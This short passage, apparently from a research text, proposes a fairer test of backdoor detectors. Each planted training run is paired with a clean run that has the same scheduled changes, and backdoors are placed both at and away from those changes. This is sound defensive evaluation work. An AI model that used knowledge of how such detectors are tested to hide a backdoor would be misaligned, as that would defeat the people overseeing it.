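A fairer test would pair each planted run with a clean run that has the same scheduled changes, and would plant some backdoors at those changes and others well away from them. A backdoor planted at a change would count as detected only if the detector could distinguish that run from its matched clean run.
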